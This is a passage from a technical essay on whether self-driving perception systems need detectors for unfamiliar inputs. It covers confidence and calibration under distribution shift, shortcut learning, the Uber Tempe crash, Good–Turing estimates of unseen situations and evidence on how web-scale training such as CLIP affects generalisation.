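| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 |

With normal training, confidence fell on the house numbers and on the other animals and objects, but it was still around 0.8 when every available answer was wrong. Training with noise almost removed the confidence on noise and greatly lowered it on house numbers, but made no difference for the other animals and objects, which look much more like the training images. A deer at the roadside is more like those animals and objects than like random noise.

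*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) gives a reason to expect lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. It hypothesizes that as inputs move away from the training distribution, a network's output often drifts towards a fixed value, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem, which concerns inputs scaled up without limit.

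Predictions that drift towards a constant can still be confident. For a classifier with the usual loss, the best constant prediction is each class's share of the training data. Cars make up 84% of the labelled objects in the daytime driving images used in the night experiment described earlier. A classifier that fell back on those shares would label any unfamiliar object "car" with a confidence of 0.84.

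The second premise of the argument for a detector should therefore be only that a network is sometimes confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, because many such inputs do lower its confidence. This makes softmax confidence a useful but unreliable detector.

### Features that predict the label only in the training data

Confidence can also stay high because an unfamiliar image contains a feature the network has learned to rely on. Suppose every bus in a training set is red and nothing else is. Colour and shape then both predict "bus" perfectly, so a network that uses only colour gets the same training loss as one that uses only shape. It also gets the same test score, because the held-out buses are red too. If the colour network is then shown a red delivery van, it will label it "bus", probably with high confidence, because the one feature it uses is strongly present.

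Researchers use two terms for this kind of problem. Shortcut learning, a term Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised in 2020, means learning a rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source but fails when conditions change. The model that recognised roadsides by their game-engine texture is an example. Underspecification, which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the same year, means that a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on the test data but behave differently on other data. Two training runs may produce such models even if they differ only in their random starting values. In the bus example, the data are underspecified and the colour rule is the shortcut.

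Sometimes a shortcut scores better than the intended rule, and training then favours it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against roughly 1% at the other two sources.

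The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia and scored them by AUROC, which here measures how well a network separates X-rays with pneumonia from those without. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. It also scored much lower when tested on each of its own hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

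The score on the combined images was higher than either separate score because a network can raise it a lot by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUROC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image were also enough.

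Zech and colleagues tested whether networks used this information by building five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
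| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on familiar sources and the worse it scored on Indiana. A developer who looked only at the test score on familiar sources would have picked the worst network for Indiana.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval is 0.552 to 0.730 for the 0.641 figure and 0.645 to 0.819 for the 0.732 figure. Networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital, but their Indiana scores were statistically indistinguishable from their scores at the hospital where they were trained.

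AUROC measures ranking, so these numbers do not measure how confident the networks were. Zech and colleagues also checked calibration and found that networks trained at NIH were poorly calibrated at Mount Sinai, and vice versa. The shortcut was also hard for people to notice. Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours. The researchers discovered this only when they went through the images by hand, after a network had learned to separate emergency patients from ward patients without error.

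### Calibration under distribution shift

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under changes of distribution. Studies from those years consistently reported that calibration got worse as the shift grew, according to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025). The rest of the system therefore can't count on a drop in accuracy coming with an equal drop in confidence that it could allow for.

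Hekler and colleagues then found that newer image classifiers break this pattern. They compared three older architectures (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and on versions with added blur, fog, noise and other damage. They measured expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. As the damage increased, calibration error rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, 10,000 photographs that other researchers later gathered by the original procedure, it rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

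The improvement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the newer models are underconfident on familiar images, meaning their accuracy is higher than their average confidence. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on familiar images, but 70% accuracy and 68% confidence on damaged ones. The gap shrinks from nine points to two only because confidence fell by less than accuracy did. Hekler and colleagues found that confidence rose relative to accuracy under shift in every architecture, though in the newer models it started lower and rose less.

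Developers often correct a model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the raw output scores by a constant chosen using familiar images. On familiar images, this cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But it left EVA's calibration error on the most heavily damaged images 0.034 higher than with no correction.

When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, adding image damage again raised calibration error along with classification error, for ConvNeXt and BEiT as well as the older models. The researchers attribute the better results on web photographs to extensive pretraining on similar images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the older Vision Transformer was pretrained on essentially the same large ImageNet collection. For anyone adapting a general model to a specialised camera, the skin results are a better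 guide than the results on web photographs.

*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. A developer can give CLIP a new class by writing its name, so the model is less restricted to choosing from a fixed set of classes. But further training on a particular task can widen the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, particularly for classes absent from that training.

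Vision-language models answer questions about an image in free text, so they can reply that an object is unfamiliar or state their confidence in words or numbers. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested overstated their confidence, while OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task. In *VL-Calibration* (2026), a manual review of 1,000 answers traced the confident errors mainly to visual hallucination, where a model describes something absent from the image or misperceives what is there.

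*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence responds to the quality of the written steps behind its answer. Confidence responded least to the quality of the visual description. The training method from *VL-Calibration* lowered the calibration error but did not make confidence more sensitive to the quality of those steps. None of these three papers tests unfamiliar images as such, but they make it doubtful that a model that misperceives a strange object would reliably state low confidence.

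### Changing classifications in the Tempe crash

In a self-driving car, an uncertain classification can cause harm even when the sensors have detected the object. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed how the software classified her.

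| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
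| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions. So when it newly classified the woman as a bicycle in a traffic lane, it predicted that she would travel along the lane like a typical bicycle, although the sensors had been recording her moving across the road for three seconds. The software treated anything in the class "other" as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

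The system had a label for unknown objects, but the label didn't help because the software predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were. An out-of-distribution flag would have been equally useless if the software had responded to it the same way.

The crash is weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs. A person walking beside a bicycle at night may have been rare or absent in the training data, but a classifier can also switch between labels for a familiar object that is distant and poorly lit. The NTSB's timeline lists classes and paths but no confidence scores, so it doesn't show that the classifier was overconfident.

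The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, so classification was not the main cause either. An attentive operator, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Uber's software delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, and did not brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable.

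After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the simulation does not show how much the path prediction fix contributed.

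## Why a larger dataset still leaves situations unseen

A larger dataset leaves less unseen, but how much less depends on how many kinds of situation there are and how rare each one is. A developer could collect every kind if roads produced only a few hundred, none of them very rare. But if roads produce a huge number of kinds that each turn up once in many millions of miles, a pattern called a long tail, even an enormous dataset misses most of them. The unseen mass, the probability that the next input is of a type absent from the training data, measures how much a dataset still misses.

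### Estimating the unseen mass

A developer can't list what a dataset lacks, but can estimate the unseen mass from the dataset itself. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a developer has $n$ short driving clips and has sorted them into types, such as "cyclist at night" or "fallen tree". The reasoning then goes as follows:

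1. Set one clip aside at random and treat the other $n-1$ as the collection.
2. The clip set aside is new to that collection exactly when its type appears only once among all $n$ clips.
3. If $N_1$ types appear exactly once, they account for $N_1$ clips, so the chance of having picked one of them is $N_1/n$.
4. The clip set aside came from the same source as the rest, so it is as good as the next clip to arrive. The chance that the next clip shows a new type is therefore also about $N_1/n$.

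The algebra confirms this. A type with probability $p_k$ appears exactly once in $n$ clips with probability $n p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}.$$

The chance that $n-1$ clips all miss type $k$ is $(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, so the right-hand side is the expected unseen mass after $n-1$ clips. This identity holds for any probabilities, and Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) trace the properties of the Good–Turing estimate to it in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*.

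In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 clips where 2,000 types appear exactly once ($N_1$ = 2,000), the estimated unseen mass is 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2%. About 1,000 of the next 500,000 clips should therefore show a type missing from the first million. Some of those 1,000 will show the same new type, so the number of new types is a little lower. Chance variation matters little here. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) shows that, in a closely related sampling model, the standard deviation of a count like $N_1$ is at most the square root of its expected value, which is about 45 here.

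The choice of types matters much more. Adding the first kangaroo to a collection that contains deer adds a new type if each species is a type, but not if all animals on the road are one type. Because no two clips are identical, types can even be defined so narrowly that every clip is its own type, which makes the estimated unseen mass 100%. An unseen mass is therefore meaningful only alongside a list of types that matter for the task.

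The estimate also requires the clips to be independent. If ten clips show the same overturned lorry from one drive, its type counts as seen ten times rather than once, although the developer has encountered only one overturned lorry. This makes the estimate too low. The developer can correct it by counting each event once.

### How the unseen mass falls as the data grows

Suppose the $k$-th most common type has probability $p_k = c/k^2$, where $c = 6/\pi^2 \approx 0.61$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The most common type then makes up 61% of clips, while the hundredth appears in about one in 16,000 clips and the thousandth in about one in 1.6 million.

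After $n$ clips, the developer has most of the types with a probability above $1/n$ and lacks most of those below it. The boundary lies where $c/k^2 = 1/n$, which is at $k = \sqrt{cn}$. The probabilities beyond any large $k$ add up to about $c/k$, so

$$\text{unseen mass} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{cn}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}} \approx \frac{0.78}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

An exact calculation gives a coefficient of 0.69 instead of 0.78, but the square root stays. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give the general rule, which they credit to Karlin. When $p_k$ is proportional to $1/k^{1/\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the number of types seen grows as $n^{\alpha}$ and the unseen mass falls as $n^{\alpha-1}$. The square root appears here because $\alpha$ is one half.

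| Clips collected | Types seen | Types seen exactly once | Unseen mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 437 | 219 | 0.22% |
| 1 million | 1,382 | 691 | 0.069% |
| 10 million | 4,370 | 2,185 | 0.022% |
| 100 million | 13,820 | 6,910 | 0.0069% |

Ten times the data cuts the unseen mass by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so a passenger in any one car encounters new types about 3.2 times less often. But a company with ten times the data may well have ten times the cars. A fleet that drives a million clips' worth of road a week, with a model trained on a million clips, encounters about 691 clips of unseen types. A fleet ten times larger, with a model trained on ten million clips, encounters about 2,185, so the company has about 3.2 times as many new cases to deal with every week.

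Heavier tails respond even less to data. If $p_k$ is proportional to $1/k^{1.25}$, ten times the data cuts the unseen mass only 1.6-fold.

More data helps much more when the distribution has a thin tail. Suppose each type is half as common as the one before, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A million clips then contain about 20 types, and the number of types seen exactly once averages about 1.4 however large the collection grows. The unseen mass is roughly $1.4/n$, so ten times the data cuts it tenfold, and a fleet ten times larger would then meet no more new cases than before. If there are only 1,000 types, all equally likely, the unseen mass is about $e^{-n/1000}$. After 10,000 clips it is about 0.005%, and there is a 96% chance that the collection contains every type. If real situations were distributed like this, a large dataset would leave nothing unfamiliar, and the third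 premise of the argument for a detector would be false.

Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) explain in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* that if there are infinitely many types of situation, new ones never stop appearing, though their number grows more slowly than the sample. The total probability of the unseen types shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Disagreement about very large datasets should therefore be about how large that remaining probability is and how much harm the unseen situations cause.

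Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator of the unseen mass achieves a given relative accuracy for all possible distributions. Their proof starts from the halving distribution above and splits each of its rarer types into two, one with a quarter of the probability and the other with three quarters, without revealing which is which. Two such distributions can produce identical samples even though the unseen mass under one is 1.4 times that under the other. The Good–Turing estimate is reliable for power-law tails because many types are seen exactly once. It is unreliable for the halving distribution, where only about one type is, but this matters less because the unseen mass is tiny in that case.

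### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same contrast to road testing in a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He compared two imaginary cases. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, so a developer who tests it for a billion miles sees about 1,000 surprises.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
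|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds met in testing | Practically all, about 10 times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises once the developer has fixed every kind met | Very many | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing and 1,000 fixes leave the vehicle about as dangerous as it was at the start.

The total number of surprises is the same in both cases, but a developer can tell the cases apart by counting repeats. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind. By Good–Turing reasoning, new kinds should then keep arriving at 990 per billion miles, or one per 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. With 100 kinds, the expected number of one-offs is about 0.05, which corresponds to about one new kind per 20 billion miles.

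Koopman chose these numbers as an illustration, and he put a question mark in the title of his slide describing the real world as heavy-tailed. In a post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he wrote that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the vehicles and fixing the failures that occur. He concluded that vehicles will have to cope with novelty and will also need a way to detect surprises.

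The argument depends on each fix working only for the kind of surprise that prompted it. That is more true of hand-written rules than of neural networks. Retraining a network on an overturned lorry may also help it with an overturned bus, in which case many of the 100,000 kinds would disappear together. However, Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, still holds that there are too many edge cases to train on them all, and recommends having people assist the vehicles remotely.

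### What miles without an event can show

If an event has probability $r$ per mile, the chance that a fleet drives $n$ miles without meeting it is $(1-r)^n$, or about $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives $rn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ miles without the event, we can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three.

In early 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. If none of them had met a horse-drawn carriage, for example, the rule of three would put the rate of encounters at no more than about one per 57 million miles, with 95% confidence. The fleet was by then driving over 4 million miles a week, so an event at that rate would still happen about every 14 weeks. According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, which would lower the bound to about one per 90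 million miles if the cars had still met no carriage.

The bound holds only if conditions stay constant, but they vary across a fleet's miles. Of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, 92.1 million were in Phoenix and 8.6 million in Atlanta. An event the fleet has never encountered in Atlanta could still happen there as often as once every 2.9 million miles. The rule gives no bound for a city where the cars have not driven. It also covers only a single event, specified in advance. To estimate the combined rate of all the events a fleet has never encountered, a developer needs to know how many kinds of event the fleet has encountered exactly once.

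In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula for deaths. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, developers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because 96 people would have to die before the estimate was that precise. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to estimate their rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety just by driving them before release.

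Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but at 4 million miles a week, driving 8.8 billion would still take over 40 years. In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) used a different criterion, based on the "Vision Zero" goal for fatal crashes, and arrived at a far lower requirement. Fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China would need only millions of miles, while Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, would require 1.9 billion. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, three million miles without a death would only put an upper bound of about one per million miles on the death rate.

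These calculations all concern total rates, and a good total rate does not show that the tail is thin. Koopman's two hypothetical vehicles, for example, had the same total rate but different tails.

### How rare the rare scenes are

Published driving datasets give some measure of how rare unusual scenes are. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes. They used automatic rules and a language model that can process images to pick out categories such as construction zones, special vehicles, vehicles cutting in, and objects like animals or furniture on the road. These scenes covered 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or 0.03% of the total, which is roughly one mile in 3,000.

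If scenes that an ordinary driver would rarely see make up 0.03% of miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would encounter about 1,200 miles of them every week.

However, the 0.03% is not an estimate of unseen mass. Construction zones and cut-ins are rare but well-known types of situation, and any large training set contains many of them. The search could also miss things that no existing label describes, because its rules relied on automatic labels from Waymo's software. Xu and colleagues partly made up for this by including a category of challenging scenes that people picked by hand.

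Other researchers define the long tail much more broadly. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios and defines part of the long tail using nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset. It ranks types of scenario from most common to rarest and counts everything beyond the first 80% of the data as long tail. Night driving qualifies because 88% of the scenarios took place in daytime. By that standard, up to a fifth of driving can be long tail, several hundred times Waymo's share. A claim that a model has trained on long-tail data therefore means little without the definition.

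Some situations are missing from a dataset for reasons unrelated to rarity. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, calculated that a car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay. They then counted the labelled objects at least that far ahead in six public datasets:

| Dataset | Pedestrians beyond the stopping distance | Vehicles beyond the stopping distance |
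|---|---|---|
| ONCE | 0 | 0 |
| nuScenes | 6 | 2,464 |
| A2D2 | 0 | 4 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 55 | 1,574 |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 0 | 0 |
| KITTI | 0 | 0 |

The Waymo Open Dataset has 12 million labelled three-dimensional boxes, but none for cars well beyond 75 metres, which are among the most common sights on a motorway. Its lidar data stopped at 75 metres and its scenes were urban, so another 12 million boxes from the same set-up would leave the same gap. This is an older research dataset, and companies' private data may be far better at long range, but it still shows why the number of examples is a poor measure of coverage. The Good–Turing estimate would also miss this kind of gap, because it assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the collected data.

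### New combinations of familiar elements

The truck towed at an odd angle was a new combination of familiar elements, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of elements. If 1,000 elements (a wheelchair, a fallen sign, low sun and so on) each appeared independently in one clip in 1,000, a collection of a million clips would contain each element about 1,000 times. But the elements form 499,500 pairs, and each pair would appear in only one clip in a million on average, so about 37% of the pairs would be missing from the collection. Roughly one new clip in eight would contain at least one of these missing pairs. Nearly all of the 166 million possible groups of three would also be missing.

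The elements of a real scene are not independent, since snow and snowploughs appear together. Most new pairs of elements are also harmless, because a wheelchair looks much the same whether or not there is a fallen sign across the street. A network doesn't have to see every pair if it can recognise each element separately.

A larger dataset can't always cover the situations a model will meet. Koopman's 2018 slides include a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole and one that missed a person in front of a dark vehicle. People, poles and dark vehicles are all common in driving data. Koopman's more recent essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflecting red lights, should count as an edge case for a robotaxi. Most people would easily recognise the child, so a developer listing strange scenes to collect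 might never think of this one.

### Changes after the data was collected

Both Good–Turing and the rule of three assume fixed probabilities, but the probabilities of situations on the road change over time. In a thesis on highly automated driving, Adee describes the setting as an "open context", a complex environment that changes continually. Koopman (2024) questions a standard definition of a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe) because it refers to a given operating environment, whereas real environments change and contain unexpected kinds of vehicle. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that removing the human driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, especially because the vehicle operates in an open world.

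Because the world changes, collecting more old data can't reduce the unseen mass below a certain level. Suppose 0.1% of next year's clips will show something that did not exist when the developer collected the training data, such as a new design of delivery robot. In the $1/k^2$ example, about 0.17% of next year's clips would then show something absent from a million old clips, and 0.11% would show something absent from 100 million.

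A fleet that records continuously can capture the new robot within days, and after retraining, every car can recognise it, but until then the robot is unfamiliar to all of them. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider a safety argument in which the developer monitors unusual situations and reacts to near misses before a similar case causes a loss. They warn that this argument must account for correlated edge cases. If a city changes its temporary road signs overnight, hundreds of cars may meet the new signs the next morning, too soon for any car to benefit from what happened to another.

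### Unseen types that the model handles anyway

An unseen type need not cause a failure. Neural networks generalise between similar cases, and a model trained on many kinds of lorry will probably recognise a new one. Unseen mass alone therefore exaggerates the danger. The expected harm per clip from unseen types is

$$H = \sum_{k\ \text{unseen}} p_k\, q_k\, h_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of type $k$, $q_k$ is the chance that the system mishandles it, and $h_k$ is the average harm when it does. In the earlier hypothetical, about 1,000 of the next 500,000 clips showed an unseen type. If the model handles 950 of these correctly, and 45 of the other 50 lead to nothing worse than needless braking, then 5 are dangerous. That is one clip in 100,000, compared with one in 500 for unseen types as a whole.

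This objection is correct. In the $1/k^2$ example, a tenfold increase in both data and fleet size produced 3.2 times as many new cases per week. If the larger dataset also halves the chance of mishandling a new case, the weekly number of mishandled cases grows only 1.6-fold. To keep that number from growing, the larger dataset would have to cut the chance of mishandling 3.2-fold. Whether models improve that quickly with scale has to be measured.

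A model's average accuracy on unseen types of object can hide failures on the types that matter. A new lorry design is easy to recognise because it resembles older ones, but generalisation helps least with types that resemble nothing in the training data. Some of these are also the most harmful to get wrong. A person lying in the road is much rarer than a plastic bag, and a car that mistakes the person for a bag could kill them.

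Waymo's own analysis reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo's rate includes crashes from every cause, so unseen types of situation can have caused such crashes at no more than that rate so far. The rate applies to the cities and conditions in which the cars already drive, and to the whole system, including any fallback, so it does not measure how well the perception model copes by itself.

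A more direct approach is to apply Good–Turing to failures instead of scenes. The developer sorts every unsafe error by cause, counts the causes that have occurred exactly once, and divides that count by the miles driven. If 40 causes had occurred once in 10 million miles, the developer should expect a new kind of failure about every 250,000 miles. Koopman's example already counts only unsafe surprises, so the objection about harmless novelty does not weaken it, but it lacks real numbers. Waymo's 0.03% can't supply them, because it includes rare scenes that the software handled well. The estimate would also leave out any failure that nobody noticed, such as when the software missed a pedestrian who then stepped back onto the pavement.

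## What web-scale training has and has not fixed

The strongest argument against a detector starts with Xu's night-driving experiment, in which training on 5,000 night images recovered most of the loss. Models can now train on hundreds of millions of web images, which show most things that people have thought worth photographing. A car company can add millions of miles of its own driving and generate scenes that are still missing. Larger models also tend to do better on inputs unlike their training data. If these trends continue, unfamiliar inputs could become so rare, and models so good at handling them, that nearly all of a detector's alarms would be false.

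The argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Scale improves generalisation, so a model trained on more data gives correct answers on more of the inputs that are still unfamiliar to it.
- Scale shrinks the set of unfamiliar inputs, because a larger training set contains more kinds of input.
- Scale empties that set, so a deployed model never meets anything unfamiliar.

If scale eliminates out-of-distribution inputs, the third premise of the argument for a detector is false. If scale only reduces the number of these inputs or helps the model generalise to them better, the premise still holds, but a detector is less valuable because there are fewer errors for it to catch.

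### CLIP and the drawings

For most of the 2010s, researchers trained image classifiers on ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. They tested robustness on images of the same classes in other forms, such as the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch or the paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R, and the models did badly.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did much better. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a dog", has numbers closest to the picture's. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report that one version of CLIP scored 63% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 42% on the sketches and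 69% on ImageNet-R. A model trained only on ImageNet that scores 68% on the photographs usually scores only about 14% on the sketches.

CLIP's accuracy on sketches could come from an ability to recognise objects in unfamiliar forms, or from the many drawings on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues investigated this with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. It contained near copies of 3.1% of the test sketches, while ImageNet contained near copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION images got 35% of the sketches right when the collection held nothing similar, and up to 69% when it held a duplicate.

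The researchers then removed the similar images and trained CLIP again:

1. They removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training set.
2. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, using another CLIP model to measure similarity.
3. They deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

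| Training data | Web images removed | Photographs | Sketches | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images plus ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without images too similar to the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without images too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the training images that were too similar to the test sketches lowered the model's score on those sketches by 5.4 points. The retrained model still scored about 30 points higher than a model trained on ImageNet would, even though its closest training image to each sketch was no more similar than the closest one in ImageNet. Near copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

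For a test sketch of a dog, the deletion removed similar sketches of dogs but left a bigger source of help, sketches of other things such as cats and lorries. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this material remained. Its team labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches) or ambiguous cases, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the pruned collection, or about 12 million images, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet, or about 5,000 images.

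"In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization" reports that CLIP did much worse on renditions when it was trained on 57 million web images that a classifier had identified as natural. The paper concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

That wording goes too far, because a model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, and then recognises a sketch of a dog, has handled a new combination. The 2023 paper left open whether this ability explains CLIP's scores. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of the improvement on drawings came from drawing becoming a familiar style, which left fewer inputs unfamiliar, and that some came from better generalisation. By analogy, if a driving model has seen wheelchairs by day, night images of cars might help it recognise a wheelchair at night, while more daytime images might not.

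The training set's content mattered more than its size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also selected the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets, and CLIP trained on these did about as well as CLIP trained on all 200 million.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied how many examples of a concept a model needs in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts, such as objects, activities and backgrounds, from 27 test sets and counted how often each occurred in five collections, each containing 3 million to 400 million captioned images. An image counted only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

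Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. For a concept with $f$ training images,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} f,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. If 1,000 images of a concept go with 50% accuracy and 10,000 go with 60%, then 70% takes 100,000 and 80% takes a million.

If each concept keeps its share of the web, a collection ten times larger has ten times as many images of every concept. If the formula also holds as a collection grows, accuracy on each concept then rises by the same $b$ points. The gap between rare and common concepts therefore stays the same until accuracy on the common ones approaches 100%.

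The relationship between how often a concept appears in training data and how accurately models recognize it is a correlation, and rare concepts may be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, is easier to mistake for something similar than a car is. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, which lowered accuracy but left the trend in place. They also found the trend in models trained on 30 million synthetic image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. Neither check varied the number of examples of one concept while holding everything else fixed, so the exact effect of adding examples remains uncertain.

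Combining several web collections may not help much with rare concepts, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them. Concept counts in four of the collections had pairwise correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, and more than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections.

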